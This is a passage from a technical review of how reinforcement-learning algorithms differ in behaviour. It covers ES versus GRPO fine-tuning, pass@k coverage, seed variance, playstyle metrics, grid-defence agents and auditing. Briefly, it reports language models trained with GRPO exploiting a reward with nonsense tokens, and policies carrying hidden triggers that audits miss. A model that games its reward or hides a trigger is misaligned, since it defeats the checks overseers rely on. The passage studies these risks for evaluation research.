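| GRPO, penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| ES, noise 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
| ES, noise 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

The averages exclude the models that produced nonsense, so if anything they make GRPO look better than it was. ES was also far more consistent from run to run.

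Qiu and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. First, ES maximises the average reward over many perturbed copies of a network, and they argue that networks close to one that cheats seldom do well. Second, GRPO varies single tokens, so it can produce a meaningless symbol by chance, get a high reward for it and make it more probable.

The second reason seems more convincing for this task. A nonsense answer gets no more reward than a correct answer of the same length, so the two methods can reach different but equally good policies, as in the two-room example. ES starts from a model that answers in words, and small changes to all its weights probably shorten those answers long before they produce strings of symbols. GRPO samples unusual tokens from the start, and the reward does not penalize them.

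The experiment is too small to show that ES resists reward hacking in general. It covers one model and one reward, and eight runs without cheating are compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 30%. A different form of ES did exploit a loophole in Q*bert, where it found the million-point bug, which earned far more than normal play. A language task in which cheating earns more reward than a correct answer would be a harder test for ES.

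### Solution coverage

When a model can try a problem many times, its accuracy on a single try matters less than whether any of its answers is correct. Researchers call the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ tries *pass@k*. To estimate it, they sample $n$ answers to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and average over problems

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With one correct answer out of four and $k = 2$, it is 3/6, so pass@2 is $1 - 3/6 = 0.5$.

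Two models can rank differently depending on $k$. Here is a made-up case with two problems:

| | Correct on problem 1 | Correct on problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 98% |

Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Best Guess* that RL fine-tuning moves models towards the first pattern and ES towards the second. The group, which again includes Qiu, trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on mathematics problems. On school mathematics, GRPO usually did better with a single try, the two methods were equal at about two tries, and ES did better after that. With enough tries, the original Qwen2.5 models also overtook their GRPO versions, but no original model overtook its ES version.

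For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Hayes and colleagues counted the problems that fine-tuning gained and lost. Here the RL model was OatZero, a public one that other researchers had trained:

| Benchmark | Gained, ES | Gained, RL | Lost, ES | Lost, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Olympiad Bench | 56 | 33 | 15 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 16 | 6 | 40 |
| Total | 84 | 52 | 24 | 106 |

ES gained more problems than RL, so it didn't keep its coverage merely by learning less. By this measure, it is RL that causes forgetting. This seems to contradict Abdi and colleagues, but the losses under RL are within mathematics, the subject of the training, while the losses under ES were in other subjects.

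The two models also failed differently. On more than a quarter of the problems that RL lost, the RL model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. The ES model's wrong answers were more varied. Varied errors help when nobody can check the answers and the model has to take the most common one, because they are less likely to outvote a correct answer. With enough answers, ES did better than RL under this kind of voting.

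A policy gradient can narrow a model's answers even when it only ever rewards correct ones. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method with probability 0.6, by a rarer but equally correct method with probability 0.2, and gets it wrong otherwise. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct methods have an advantage of +0.2 and the wrong answer −0.8. In the simplest kind of policy, with one adjustable number per answer, the expected update to each number is proportional to probability times advantage:

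| | Probability | Advantage | Update | Probability after a step of size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct method | 0.60 | +0.2 | +0.12 | 0.77 |
| Rare correct method | 0.20 | +0.2 | +0.04 | 0.17 |
| Wrong answer | 0.20 | −0.8 | −0.16 | 0.06 |

The rare method becomes less likely even though it is correct, so the model is less likely to solve another problem that requires it.

Ba and colleagues checked the result by giving ES and GRPO equal computation. GRPO again improved single-try accuracy more, while ES had higher average pass@16 and pass@32. After training on school mathematics, GRPO fell below the original model at both 16 and 32 tries in 15 of 18 comparisons. On difficult science questions, policy entropy dropped substantially during GRPO training but hardly changed during ES training. They also trained models with the two methods in sequence, in both orders, to combine GRPO's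 single-try accuracy with ES's coverage.

Two groups found the difference in coverage, which makes it the best-supported behavioural difference between ES and GRPO. It may come from how the models chose tokens during training rather than from evolution itself. In Hayes and colleagues' training runs, the ES copies always chose the most probable token, while GRPO sampled its answers at random. Once the most probable answer is correct, ES gains nothing by raising its probability from 0.6 to 0.99, beyond the margin it needs to withstand the noise in the weights. GRPO gains a great deal, because it would otherwise sample a different answer 40% of the time. Training ES on randomly sampled answers would test this explanation. If its coverage then shrank like GRPO's, the way of choosing tokens would be responsible.

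## Variation within one algorithm: seeds, code and settings

A difference between two algorithms means little unless it is larger than the differences between runs of the same algorithm. Those runs can differ because of the random seed, the implementation or the chosen settings.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers train three agents with algorithm A and three with algorithm B, and all six reach the same score. The researchers then measure one aspect of style, the share of time each agent spends on the left side of the screen. Here are two possible outcomes, with the average distances between runs in percentage points:

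| | Runs of A | Runs of B | Distance among runs of A | Distance among runs of B | Distance between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 20%, 25%, 30% | 60%, 65%, 70% | 6.7 | 6.7 | 40 |
| Case 2 | 5%, 10%, 60% | 30%, 80%, 85% | 36.7 | 36.7 | 46.7 |

A's agents average 25% and B's average 65% in both cases, so a table of averages would look the same. Case 1 supports an effect of the algorithm, because every run of A is far from every run of B. Case 2 doesn't, because two runs of A typically differ almost as much as a run of A and a run of B. In case 2, someone who trained only one agent with each algorithm could have got 60% for A and 30% for B, and wrongly concluded that A's agents average higher than B's.

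With three runs per algorithm, shuffling the labels can't give a p-value below 1/10, because there are only ten ways to divide six runs into two groups of three. In case 1, only the real division gives a gap of at least 40 points between the group averages, so the p-value is 1/10. In case 2, two of the ten divisions do, so it is 2/10. The smallest possible p-value is 1/35 with four runs per algorithm and 1/126 with five. Beylier and colleagues had ten agents per algorithm, which is one reason their attention profiles are good evidence of a difference.

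Real results include both cases. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained agents with two reward objectives, using three seeds for each, and measured how far the agents' behaviour depended on their reasoning. The scores were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the first objective and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 for the second. On average, two runs with the first objective differed by 0.12, more than the 0.07 between runs with different objectives. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), by contrast, all 50 runs of a new method earned higher returns in a traffic task than every run of DQN. This separation is as clear as in case 1, though it concerns returns and not style.

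### Measuring style as a distance

Time on the left side of the screen is an arbitrary measure of playstyle. *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization* (Lin, Chiu and Wu, 2021) proposed a distance that compares the actions two players take in the same situations, so nobody has to choose a feature in advance.

Two recordings of a game rarely contain exactly the same screen, so the method has to group similar ones. Shrinking the screen still leaves too many possibilities, since even an 8 by 8 pixel image with 16 brightness levels has $16^{64}$ possible values. Lin and colleagues trained a network to compress each observation into a short code of $B$ parts and replace each part with the nearest of $K$ learned patterns. This gives $K^B$ possible states, usually $2^{20}$, or about a million. The network had to reconstruct the screen from the code and also predict the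 player's action, which encouraged it to keep the details that matter for play.

Let $\phi(o)$ be the discrete state for observation $o$. The playstyle distance between recordings $A$ and $B$ is

$$d(A,B) = \tfrac12\, \mathbb E_{o \sim A}\left[W_2(\pi_A, \pi_B \mid \phi(o))\right] + \tfrac12\, \mathbb E_{o \sim B}\left[W_2(\pi_A, \pi_B \mid \phi(o))\right]$$

where the averages include only states that occur in both recordings. $W_2$ is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one player's distribution of actions into the other's. For example, suppose the players share two states, with distances of 0.1 and 0.9. Player A is in the first state 90% of the time and player B 50% of the time. The average is 0.18 over A's observations and 0.50 over B's, so the playstyle distance is 0.34.

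To test the metric, Lin and colleagues made separate recordings of each player and matched each new recording to the closest earlier one:

| Players | Number of styles | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving programs with different target speeds and amounts of noise | 25 | 4% | 69.7% |
| People using a speed boost in a racing game | 6 | 16.7% | 93.1% |
| Trained agents on seven Atari games | 20 | 5% | 79.7% to 98.7% |

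The people had instructions to keep to one style, which probably made them easier to recognise. The Atari result is more relevant here. The 20 agents came from four value-based algorithms (DQN, C51, Rainbow and IQN) with five seeds each, and the metric was used to identify the exact agent. Identifying the algorithm correctly every time but guessing among its five seeds would have given 20% accuracy. Each seed therefore produced its own recognisable way of playing, and the Atari zoo's frame classifier may have recognised individual agents instead of algorithms.

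Two styles can be nearly alike and still easy to tell apart, so high accuracy doesn't mean that the styles were far apart. Part of the accuracy may also come from agents repeating the same sequences, since Atari games contain little randomness. Even matching only pixel-identical screens identified the right agent 15% to 71% of the time. The average distances within and between the four algorithms would be more useful than the accuracy, and the same recordings would be enough to calculate them.

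The metric also doesn't measure differences in where players go. If one Seaquest agent surfaces and another stays at the bottom, it compares them only in the states they share, and if they share none, the distance is undefined. *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games* (Lin, 2024) presents a later version that uses several sizes of state at once and accounts for overlap, which is the number of states both players visited divided by the number either visited. This version identified players with over 90% accuracy from fewer than 512 screen-action pairs, less than half an episode. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) also applied the approach to telling 200 Go players apart.

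Kanervisto and colleagues compare the states that agents visit and ignore their actions. They point out that in a very random environment, two agents can choose quite different actions and still move around in much the same way. A comparison of algorithms should probably report both the distance between the agents' actions and the distance between the states they visit.

### How far runs of one algorithm differ

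In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) define the variation in behaviour within an algorithm $\mathcal A$ as

$$\mathcal V(\mathcal A) = \mathbb E_{\pi_i, \pi_j \sim \mathcal A}\left[\mathbb E_{s \sim \mu}\left[D(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s), \pi_j(\cdot \mid s))\right]\right]$$

Here $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are policies from two independent runs, $\mu$ is the distribution of states that the algorithm's agents visit, and $D$ is a divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. Because $\mu$ depends on the algorithm, the formula measures distance only within one algorithm. Comparing algorithms A and B requires states pooled from both.

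Researchers trained ten agents on each of 18 simulated control tasks with two versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method with an entropy bonus. Returns were high, but the divergence between runs was very large. In a running task, three agents started from the same position, but one made a small hop, one walked, and one made a medium hop followed by a bigger jump.

Some of the large divergence may only reflect how little noise there is in the agents' actions. For two normal action distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\delta$ apart, the KL divergence is $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Increasing $\sigma$ tenfold cuts the divergence a hundredfold, even if the means stay the same. Hussing and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between actions directly.

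They found that the amount of variation depends on the temperature $\alpha$ of the entropy bonus. If two runs' estimates $Q$ of each action's value in a state differ by at most $\Delta$, and both runs choose actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, the divergence between them is at most $2\Delta/\alpha$. In the earlier example of two equally good rooms, suppose one run estimates 5.9 for left and 6.1 for right, and another estimates the reverse. At $\alpha = 0.01$ they almost always choose different rooms, and the divergence is 20. At $\alpha = 1$ one goes right 55% of the time and the other 45%, and the divergence is 0.02.

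Hussing and colleagues' method, QED, raises the temperature in states where two critics within one run disagree. When its strength was well chosen, it cut the divergence between runs about a hundredfold and reduced the distance between actions, without lowering returns. A high fixed temperature also made runs more alike, but it lowered average returns. By the same reasoning, runs of DQN, which has no entropy bonus, may vary more than runs of a method that has one, though the experiments on SAC don't test this.

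Scores also vary between runs, and between games played by one trained agent. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained A2C, PPO and ACKTR on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had every agent play 100 games. For PPO on Breakout, the mean was 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2, but individual scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. For A2C on Q*bert, the scores formed two clusters, and the mean of 2,425 was among the least common results. ACKTR and PPO didn't show these clusters on Q*bert, so the game alone probably doesn't produce them. The clusters may reflect a difference between algorithms that a table of means wouldn't show.

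A small standard error from many games can be misleading, because games played by one agent don't show how much the algorithm varies. With $n$ agents playing $m$ games each, the variance of the algorithm's average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{game}}^2}{nm}$$

If scores have a standard deviation of 50 points between seeds and 100 between games, three agents trained from different seeds and playing 100 games each give a mean score with a standard error of 29 points. With ten agents playing 30 games each, the total is still 300 games, but the standard error falls to 17 points. Having the three agents play 1,000 games each would barely reduce their standard error.

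Clary and colleagues also warn against choosing the best of several runs, since this favours algorithms whose results vary more. If ten runs have the same true average but their measured averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best will look about 15 points better than it is, or about 31 points better if the standard deviation is 20.

Later experiments show that a few runs can easily miss a whole type of outcome. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* reports that one version of Q-learning produced two groups of agents on a simulated gene-therapy task, and 16 of the 50 agents completed a key sequence in at most 15% of episodes. At that rate, three runs would include no failures 31% of the time, and ten runs would include none 2% of the time. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), three DQN runs on LunarLander scored between −31.6 and 180.0, and one of them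 crashed.

The seed can cause such differences by itself. With *GzDRL* (2026), a system for training simulated robots, five runs with the same seed produced identical networks, while five with different seeds had returns that varied by 7%. Seeds seem to matter less when all runs learn from the same data. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) compared four algorithms that learn from fixed datasets, and its average variances correspond to a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 7 percentage points in success rate. A likely reason is that when an agent collects its own data, a small early difference can change what it experiences later. The tasks also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

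Agents that behave identically can still differ internally. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks to imitate the same expert at driving a taxi, changing only the seed. They calculated every state each network could reach while completing five jobs and found that 82 networks behaved identically. But saliency scores ranked the inputs differently across these networks. For example, fuel ranked above the taxi's horizontal position in some and below it in others.

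Gross and colleagues tested five of these networks, each with a different ranking, on more jobs than in training. With seven jobs, their chances of success were 0%, 100%, 0%, 18% and 94%. The test included no networks with matching rankings, so the different rankings may not be the cause. But it shows that seeds alone can produce agents with the same score and style but very different brittleness. If one DQN agent and one PPO agent fail under different conditions, that is therefore only weak evidence that the algorithm made the difference.

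### Code-level details in PPO and TRPO

The name of an algorithm doesn't fully specify the program that researchers run. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) identified nine additions in a standard PPO program that its TRPO counterpart lacked. For example, the PPO program rescaled and clipped the rewards, normalised the observations, set the starting weights in a special way and lowered the learning rate during training, none of which is specific to PPO.

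To separate these details from the algorithm, they trained each algorithm with and without them, and also trained a version of PPO with the details but without its clipped objective. They tuned each version and trained at least 80 agents for each average:

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
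| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with the details, without clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

The usual comparison, between the first and fourth rows, gives PPO a 470-point lead on Hopper. When both algorithms have the details, PPO leads by only 47 points on Hopper, and TRPO leads by 224 on Humanoid.

In Engstrom and colleagues' comparison of PPO and TRPO, implementation details mattered more than the algorithm on all three tasks, but the algorithm still mattered on two of them. When both algorithms used these details, their 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap on Walker2d, where PPO did better, or on Humanoid, where TRPO did. Engstrom and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of algorithm had no significant effect once the details were the same therefore seems too strong. The intervals for full PPO and PPO without clipping also don't overlap on Walker2d, so *A Survey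 of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) goes too far when it reports that the two versions were indistinguishable.

The implementation details also changed how training proceeded. On Humanoid, the divergence between successive policies rose throughout training in PPO without the details, but peaked about halfway and then fell in PPO with them. Engstrom and colleagues didn't measure style of play, but some of the details, such as reward clipping, could affect it.

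According to the same survey, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021) trained 250,000 agents and found that normalising observations, the starting weights and the learning-rate schedule explained most of the variation in results. Huang and colleagues (2022) catalogued 37 details needed to reproduce PPO's results on Atari.

According to the survey, the most consequential detail is how the program handles time limits. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for balancing a pole, with a discount factor of 0.99, and the program stops the episode after a fixed time. If the pole would have stayed up indefinitely, the correct target for the last step is 100. A program that treats the time limit as a fall sets the target to 1. This error would distort DQN's action values and the critic in A2C or PPO, but it wouldn't directly affect ES or the GA, which don't estimate values. A mistake in the shared environment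 code could therefore look like a difference between algorithm families.

### What a fair comparison requires

Each requirement has a cost:

| What to control | Arrangement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Compare saved copies with the same score | A partly trained copy of the better algorithm may face a finished copy of the worse one |
| Data | Give each algorithm the same amount of play, and test it with and without a replay buffer | Some combinations are unstable or rarely used in practice |
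| Architecture | Use the same hidden layers | The shared network may suit one algorithm better, and the outputs still differ |
| Exploration | Use the same rule for choosing actions when recording play | The rule may not suit every policy |
| Tuning | Try the same number of settings for each algorithm | The number of training runs multiplies |
| Number of runs | Train at least five agents per algorithm, and preferably ten | The cost grows in proportion |

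Matching scores by discarding weak runs can leave an unrepresentative sample. If nine of ten runs of algorithm A reach the target score but only two of ten runs of algorithm B do, those two may be unusual for B in style as well as in skill. Researchers should report how many runs they excluded, and ideally compare the agents at several scores.

Exploration is awkward to standardise because it is part of what distinguishes the algorithms. Making DQN and PPO explore the same way during training would isolate the learning rule, but it would also remove one of the most likely sources of different styles. The rule for choosing actions after training is easier to standardise, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises removing the randomness only when the policy still makes sense without it. For example, a policy that goes left or right with equal probability has no single most probable action.

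Tuning usually takes the most compute. Comparing two algorithms on four games with ten runs each takes 80 training runs. Trying 20 settings per algorithm on each game, with three seeds per setting, adds 480. Tuning on only one game reduces the tuning runs to 120, but it favours whichever algorithm is less sensitive to its settings or happens to suit that game.

Engstrom and colleagues could train at least 1,200 agents for their table because their networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units. Hussing and colleagues' experiments, with ten seeds on 18 tasks, took about 4,000 hours of GPU time, not counting debugging and failed runs. A study of style on Atari or with language models would have to cover fewer tasks to allow enough runs on each. Ten runs on each of two games are more useful than two runs on each of ten games for separating an algorithm's effect from the seed's, although the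 result may not hold for other games.

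## Choosing and checking an agent for deployment

Someone choosing between two trained agents often knows only their scores and which algorithms trained them. In *ROAM*, Haider, Mali and colleagues (2026) compared how a DQN agent and a PPO agent defended simulated power grids against false sensor readings. Much of the apparent difference in style came from how the researchers sampled each agent's actions.

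### Two agents that defend a power grid

An attacker who knows the grid can send false readings that fit together well enough to pass the control centre's check for bad data. The agent makes this harder by shuffling the sensors' labels, so that a false reading meant for one sensor lands on another, where it is more likely to look wrong. At each step the agent chooses what share of the sensors to shuffle (25% to 80%), which ones to shuffle, and how the control centre will restore the labels. The control centre can restore them with a secret key, which is fast, or by predicting what each sensor should read and matching the readings to the predictions, which takes about 60 times as long.

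Haider and colleagues gave both algorithms the same task and reward on three standard test grids, named after their number of buses (junctions). The table shows the average share of sensors shuffled in the last 100 training episodes and in 50 test episodes. During testing, each agent always took its highest-rated action.

| Grid | DQN, training | PPO, training | DQN, test | PPO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
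| 14-bus | 73.8% | 52.9% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| 57-bus | 64.3% | 52.6% | 70.0% | 79.7% |
| 118-bus | 73.9% | 52.8% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

DQN shuffled more sensors than PPO on every grid during training, but in the test PPO shuffled more on two of the three.

PPO's training averages are close to 52.5%, the midpoint of the range. The spread of the results suggests that PPO was choosing almost at random, whereas Haider and colleagues explain that its policy had not yet settled on a preferred setting. The agent has 12 levels to choose from (25%, 30% and so on up to 80%), and random choices among them have a standard deviation of 17.3 points. An episode lasts about 200 steps, so if the choices were random, the episode averages should have a standard deviation of $17.3/\sqrt{200}$, or 1.22 points. The published values are between 1.22 and 1.29.

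A nearly random policy can appear to have a strong preference if it always takes its most probable action. Suppose PPO chose the 80% level with probability 9% and each of the other levels with probability about 8.3%. Sampling from these probabilities gives an average of 52.7%, as in training, while always taking the most probable level gives 80% every time. Haider and colleagues don't publish the probabilities, so PPO's real preference may have been stronger than this.

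DQN changed less because it was already taking its preferred action 95% of the time in late training. If it preferred 75% and otherwise chose at random, averaging 52.5%, its overall average would be 0.95 × 75 + 0.05 × 52.5 = 73.9%, which matches the 14-bus and 118-bus results. On the 57-bus grid, the same calculation with a preference of 70% gives 69.1%, well above the 64.3% in the table, so DQN's preference on that grid must have differed between late training and the test.

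Neither agent was better overall in the test. On the 118-bus grid, 1.05% of attacks on PPO hit their target undetected, compared with 1.70% for DQN. But the readings the control centre recovered for the targeted sensors were off by 17.7% with PPO and 5.0% with DQN.

Haider and colleagues also trained an attacker by trial and error, and concluded that PPO recovered the readings more robustly against it. However, the attacker had trained only against DQN. On the 118-bus grid, the error quadrupled to 20.6% for DQN but hardly rose for PPO, reaching 19.4%, as we would expect if the attacker had specialised in DQN's weaknesses. On the 57-bus grid, the error nearly doubled for both. A fair test would train a separate attacker against each agent. It would also need several training runs per algorithm, because the published spreads show only the variation between episodes.

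### The argument from style to trust

The case for looking at style before approving an agent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents with equal scores can act differently.
2. Some of these differences matter outside the test.
3. The score does not reveal them.
4. Therefore, approval needs more than a score.

There is good evidence that agents with equal scores can behave differently. *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tests four policies that control a robot from images and instructions, running each policy five times in each of 60 situations. It compares the policies in pairs, using only runs in which both succeeded. The robot's hand movements differed more between policies than between repeated runs of one policy, by a median of 8.2 millimetres.

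Whether such a difference matters depends on the use. An eight-millimetre difference is harmless when a robot puts a cup on an empty table, but not when it reaches past a glass. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) gives the example of two driving agents that overtake a car on different sides and soon end up in the same place. The difference in how much the grid agents rely on the secret key has more serious consequences. Late in training, DQN had the control centre use the key to restore about 88% of the shuffled labels on two of the grids, while PPO had it restore about 50%. Relying on the key does no harm as long as it stays secret. In a separate experiment, Haider and colleagues shuffled 80% of the sensors and used the key to restore all the labels. The share of undetected attacks rose from 2.3% to 8.7% when the attacker also had the key.

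An average score over ordinary test conditions does not reveal such differences, but scores under other conditions can. When Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks in Breakout, the scores of the value-based agents collapsed. To find a weakness this way, someone has to think of the right test first.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, show how difficult this can be. In their example, chance sends the agent down one of $M$ branches, and every step earns the same reward whatever the agent does. There are $M$ possible policies, and policy $i$ takes an unusual action only on branch $i$. All of them have the same return. An auditor who may ask what the agent would do in any state learns about only one branch per question, so after $n$ questions the chance of identifying the policy is at most

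$$\frac{n+1}{M}$$

With 1,000 branches, 100 questions give a chance of at most 10.1%, and reaching 95% takes at least 949 questions.

The problem is hard because each policy differs from the rest in only one place. If 1,024 policies differed in ten yes-or-no choices at known states, ten questions would identify any of them. Shihab and colleagues say that having many equally good policies doesn't by itself make auditing hard, and that they designed the environment to isolate the difficulty of finding a single difference. Their result also assumes that the auditor sees only actions. Still, an agent could pose this problem in practice if someone tampered with its training to plant a hidden trigger.

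The conclusion therefore holds if "a score" means an average on a standard benchmark. It would hold even if the choice of algorithm made no difference, because Gross and colleagues' taxi-driving networks had very different success rates on longer jobs when only their random seeds differed.

The claim that knowing the algorithm predicts how an agent will fail is much stronger, and would require a pattern that persists across tasks, settings and training runs. Some patterns are consistent enough to suggest what to test first, such as changed colours for a DQN agent, or abilities outside the training task for a language model fine-tuned with ES. But nobody could have predicted just from knowing that the agent was trained with PPO that it would shuffle half the sensors on one grid and 80% on another.

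### Showing people where two agents disagree

Amitai and Amir developed a way for people to compare two agents directly. Earlier methods made a separate video of each agent's most important moments. Two good agents often act alike in those moments, so the videos may look the same even if the agents differ elsewhere.

The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm runs one agent (the "Leader") and checks at every step which action the other (the "Disagreer") would choose. When their choices differ, it lets the Disagreer act on its own for 5 or 10 steps, records the result, then returns to the same point and continues with the Leader. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which situations come up.

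This produces far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the algorithm ranks them by

$$\left| V(s_L) - V(s_D) \right|$$

where $s_L$ and $s_D$ are the states the Leader and the Disagreer end up in, and $V$ is the sum of both agents' estimates of a state's value, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The five highest-ranked disagreements, apart from near-duplicates, become short video clips that show both agents at once.

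The ranking can miss an important kind of disagreement, as these made-up values show:

| | Value of the Leader's end state (to Leader, to Disagreer) | Value of the Disagreer's end state (to Leader, to Disagreer) | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both prefer the Leader's end state | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.3 | 1.7 − 0.7 = 1.0 |
| Each prefers its own end state | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.9 | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 |

In the second row, the agents have opposite priorities. For example, one driver values speed and the other values distance from other cars. The algorithm ranks this disagreement last, so it is better suited to finding the more skilful agent than to showing how two equally skilful agents differ.

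The two user studies are consistent with this. In the first, 74 people watched videos of agents playing Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, and picked the better player in each of three pairs. Those who saw the agents' disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs than those who saw separate videos of each agent, even though two of the agents had average scores only 10% apart. One clip in the separate videos showed the best agent jumping back and forth between logs, which some viewers took as indecision.

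In the second study, 45 people watched agents drive on a motorway and judged which agent had more of a trait, such as keeping its distance. Participants judged significantly more accurately with the disagreement videos for one of the two pairs of agents, mostly because the separate video of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. Their confidence didn't differ significantly between the methods in either study, even where their accuracy did.

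All of these agents learned action values and always took the action with the highest one, so the method would need some changes to work across families. PPO's critic could supply the values for the ranking, but an agent trained with ES has no value estimates. PPO also samples its actions, so two copies of the same PPO agent could appear to disagree. Having it always take its most probable action would prevent this, but it might then play in a style it doesn't have in use, as with the grid agents.

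*Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) collects disagreements between agents in the same way, then uses the states that follow to infer each agent's preferences. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes policies as logical rules and measures the distance between two agents' rules during training. In one task, the policies of two agents with a common goal grew further apart, probably because each had learned to cover a different part of the task. Their total return curve did not show this division of labour.

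### Measuring spread and worst cases

Other methods keep the score but look beyond its average. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured variation within one training run, between training runs, and between episodes played by one finished agent. In each case they calculated dispersion and risk. Their measure of dispersion is usually the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Risk is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst results:

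$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb E\left[X \mid X \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\right]$$

where $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)$ is the score that marks off the worst fraction $\alpha$.

Suppose two agents play 20 episodes each. Agent A scores 100 in 18 episodes and 0 in the other two. Agent B scores 70 twice, 80 six times, 90 four times, 100 six times and 110 twice.

| | Mean | Interquartile range | CVaR, worst 10% |
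|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 100 − 100 = 0 | (0 + 0) / 2 = 0 |
| Agent B | 90 | 100 − 80 = 20 | (70 + 70) / 2 = 70 |

Agents A and B have the same mean score. Agent A looks perfectly consistent by the interquartile range, which excludes the best and worst quarters of scores, but its CVaR, the average of its worst scores, shows that it sometimes fails completely. Agent B is the better choice when a score of zero is unacceptable.

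Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms 30 times on each of several simulated robot tasks. SAC and TD3, two off-policy actor-critic methods, had the best median performance, with similar results, but SAC was more reliable during training on every measure. The finished agents from both methods ranked fairly low for reliability. On Atari, Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. All four Atari algorithms belonged to the DQN family, so those results only show differences within that family.

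Someone who will deploy one finished agent needs to know how much its performance varies between episodes, while someone who will retrain the agent every month also needs to know how much performance varies between runs. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) measures both kinds of variation in agents that defend computer networks. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines these reliability measures with measures specific to epidemic control, where average rewards were too similar and too noisy to compare the algorithms. Adding the reliability measures hardly changed the ranking of the algorithms, and the best one stayed the same.

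Even deciding which agent has the better average can take more trials than expected. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a statistical test that lets researchers stop comparing two robot policies as soon as the result is clear. In one experiment with a real robot, 200 trials per policy weren't enough to show which was better. That is unsurprising if the policies were close. If their true success rates were 80% and 85%, for example, the difference measured over 200 trials each would have a standard error of 3.8 points. "Equal" scores may therefore only mean that the test was too small to separate the two agents.

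### Searching for rare failures

CVaR needs failures in the data, and a good agent may produce very few. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026), a PPO agent for Cart Pole failed in 226 of 100,000 random tests. Chan and colleagues ran 30 episodes for each finished robot agent. With the Cart Pole agent's failure rate, 30 episodes would include no failure 93% of the time.

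Many automatic testing methods search for failures by following low rewards. On Cart Pole this doesn't work, because every successful episode earns exactly 500 points and a near miss looks the same as an easy success. Lin, Meng and Zheng instead begin with the situations that the task itself suggests are hardest, such as a cart that starts near the edge of its range with the pole already tilting. They then spread further tests evenly over the remaining possibilities. The table shows the average number of tests before the first failure:

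| Task | Hardest situations first | Random testing | Best reward-guided method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 63 | 492 | 1,617 |
| Lunar Lander | 70 | 533 | 567 |
| Mountain Car | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,117 |

The reward-guided methods did worse than random testing on Cart Pole, but one of them was by far the best on Mountain Car, where low rewards surround the region in which the agent fails. The researchers' guess about that region was also slightly wrong, so a tester who doesn't know the task well would do better using both approaches.

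### Do agents from different families fail independently?

Haider and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of DQN and PPO might defend the grid better than either alone, though they didn't test one. The idea is attractive if the agents fail independently, because two agents that each fail in 1% of situations would then both fail in only 0.01%.

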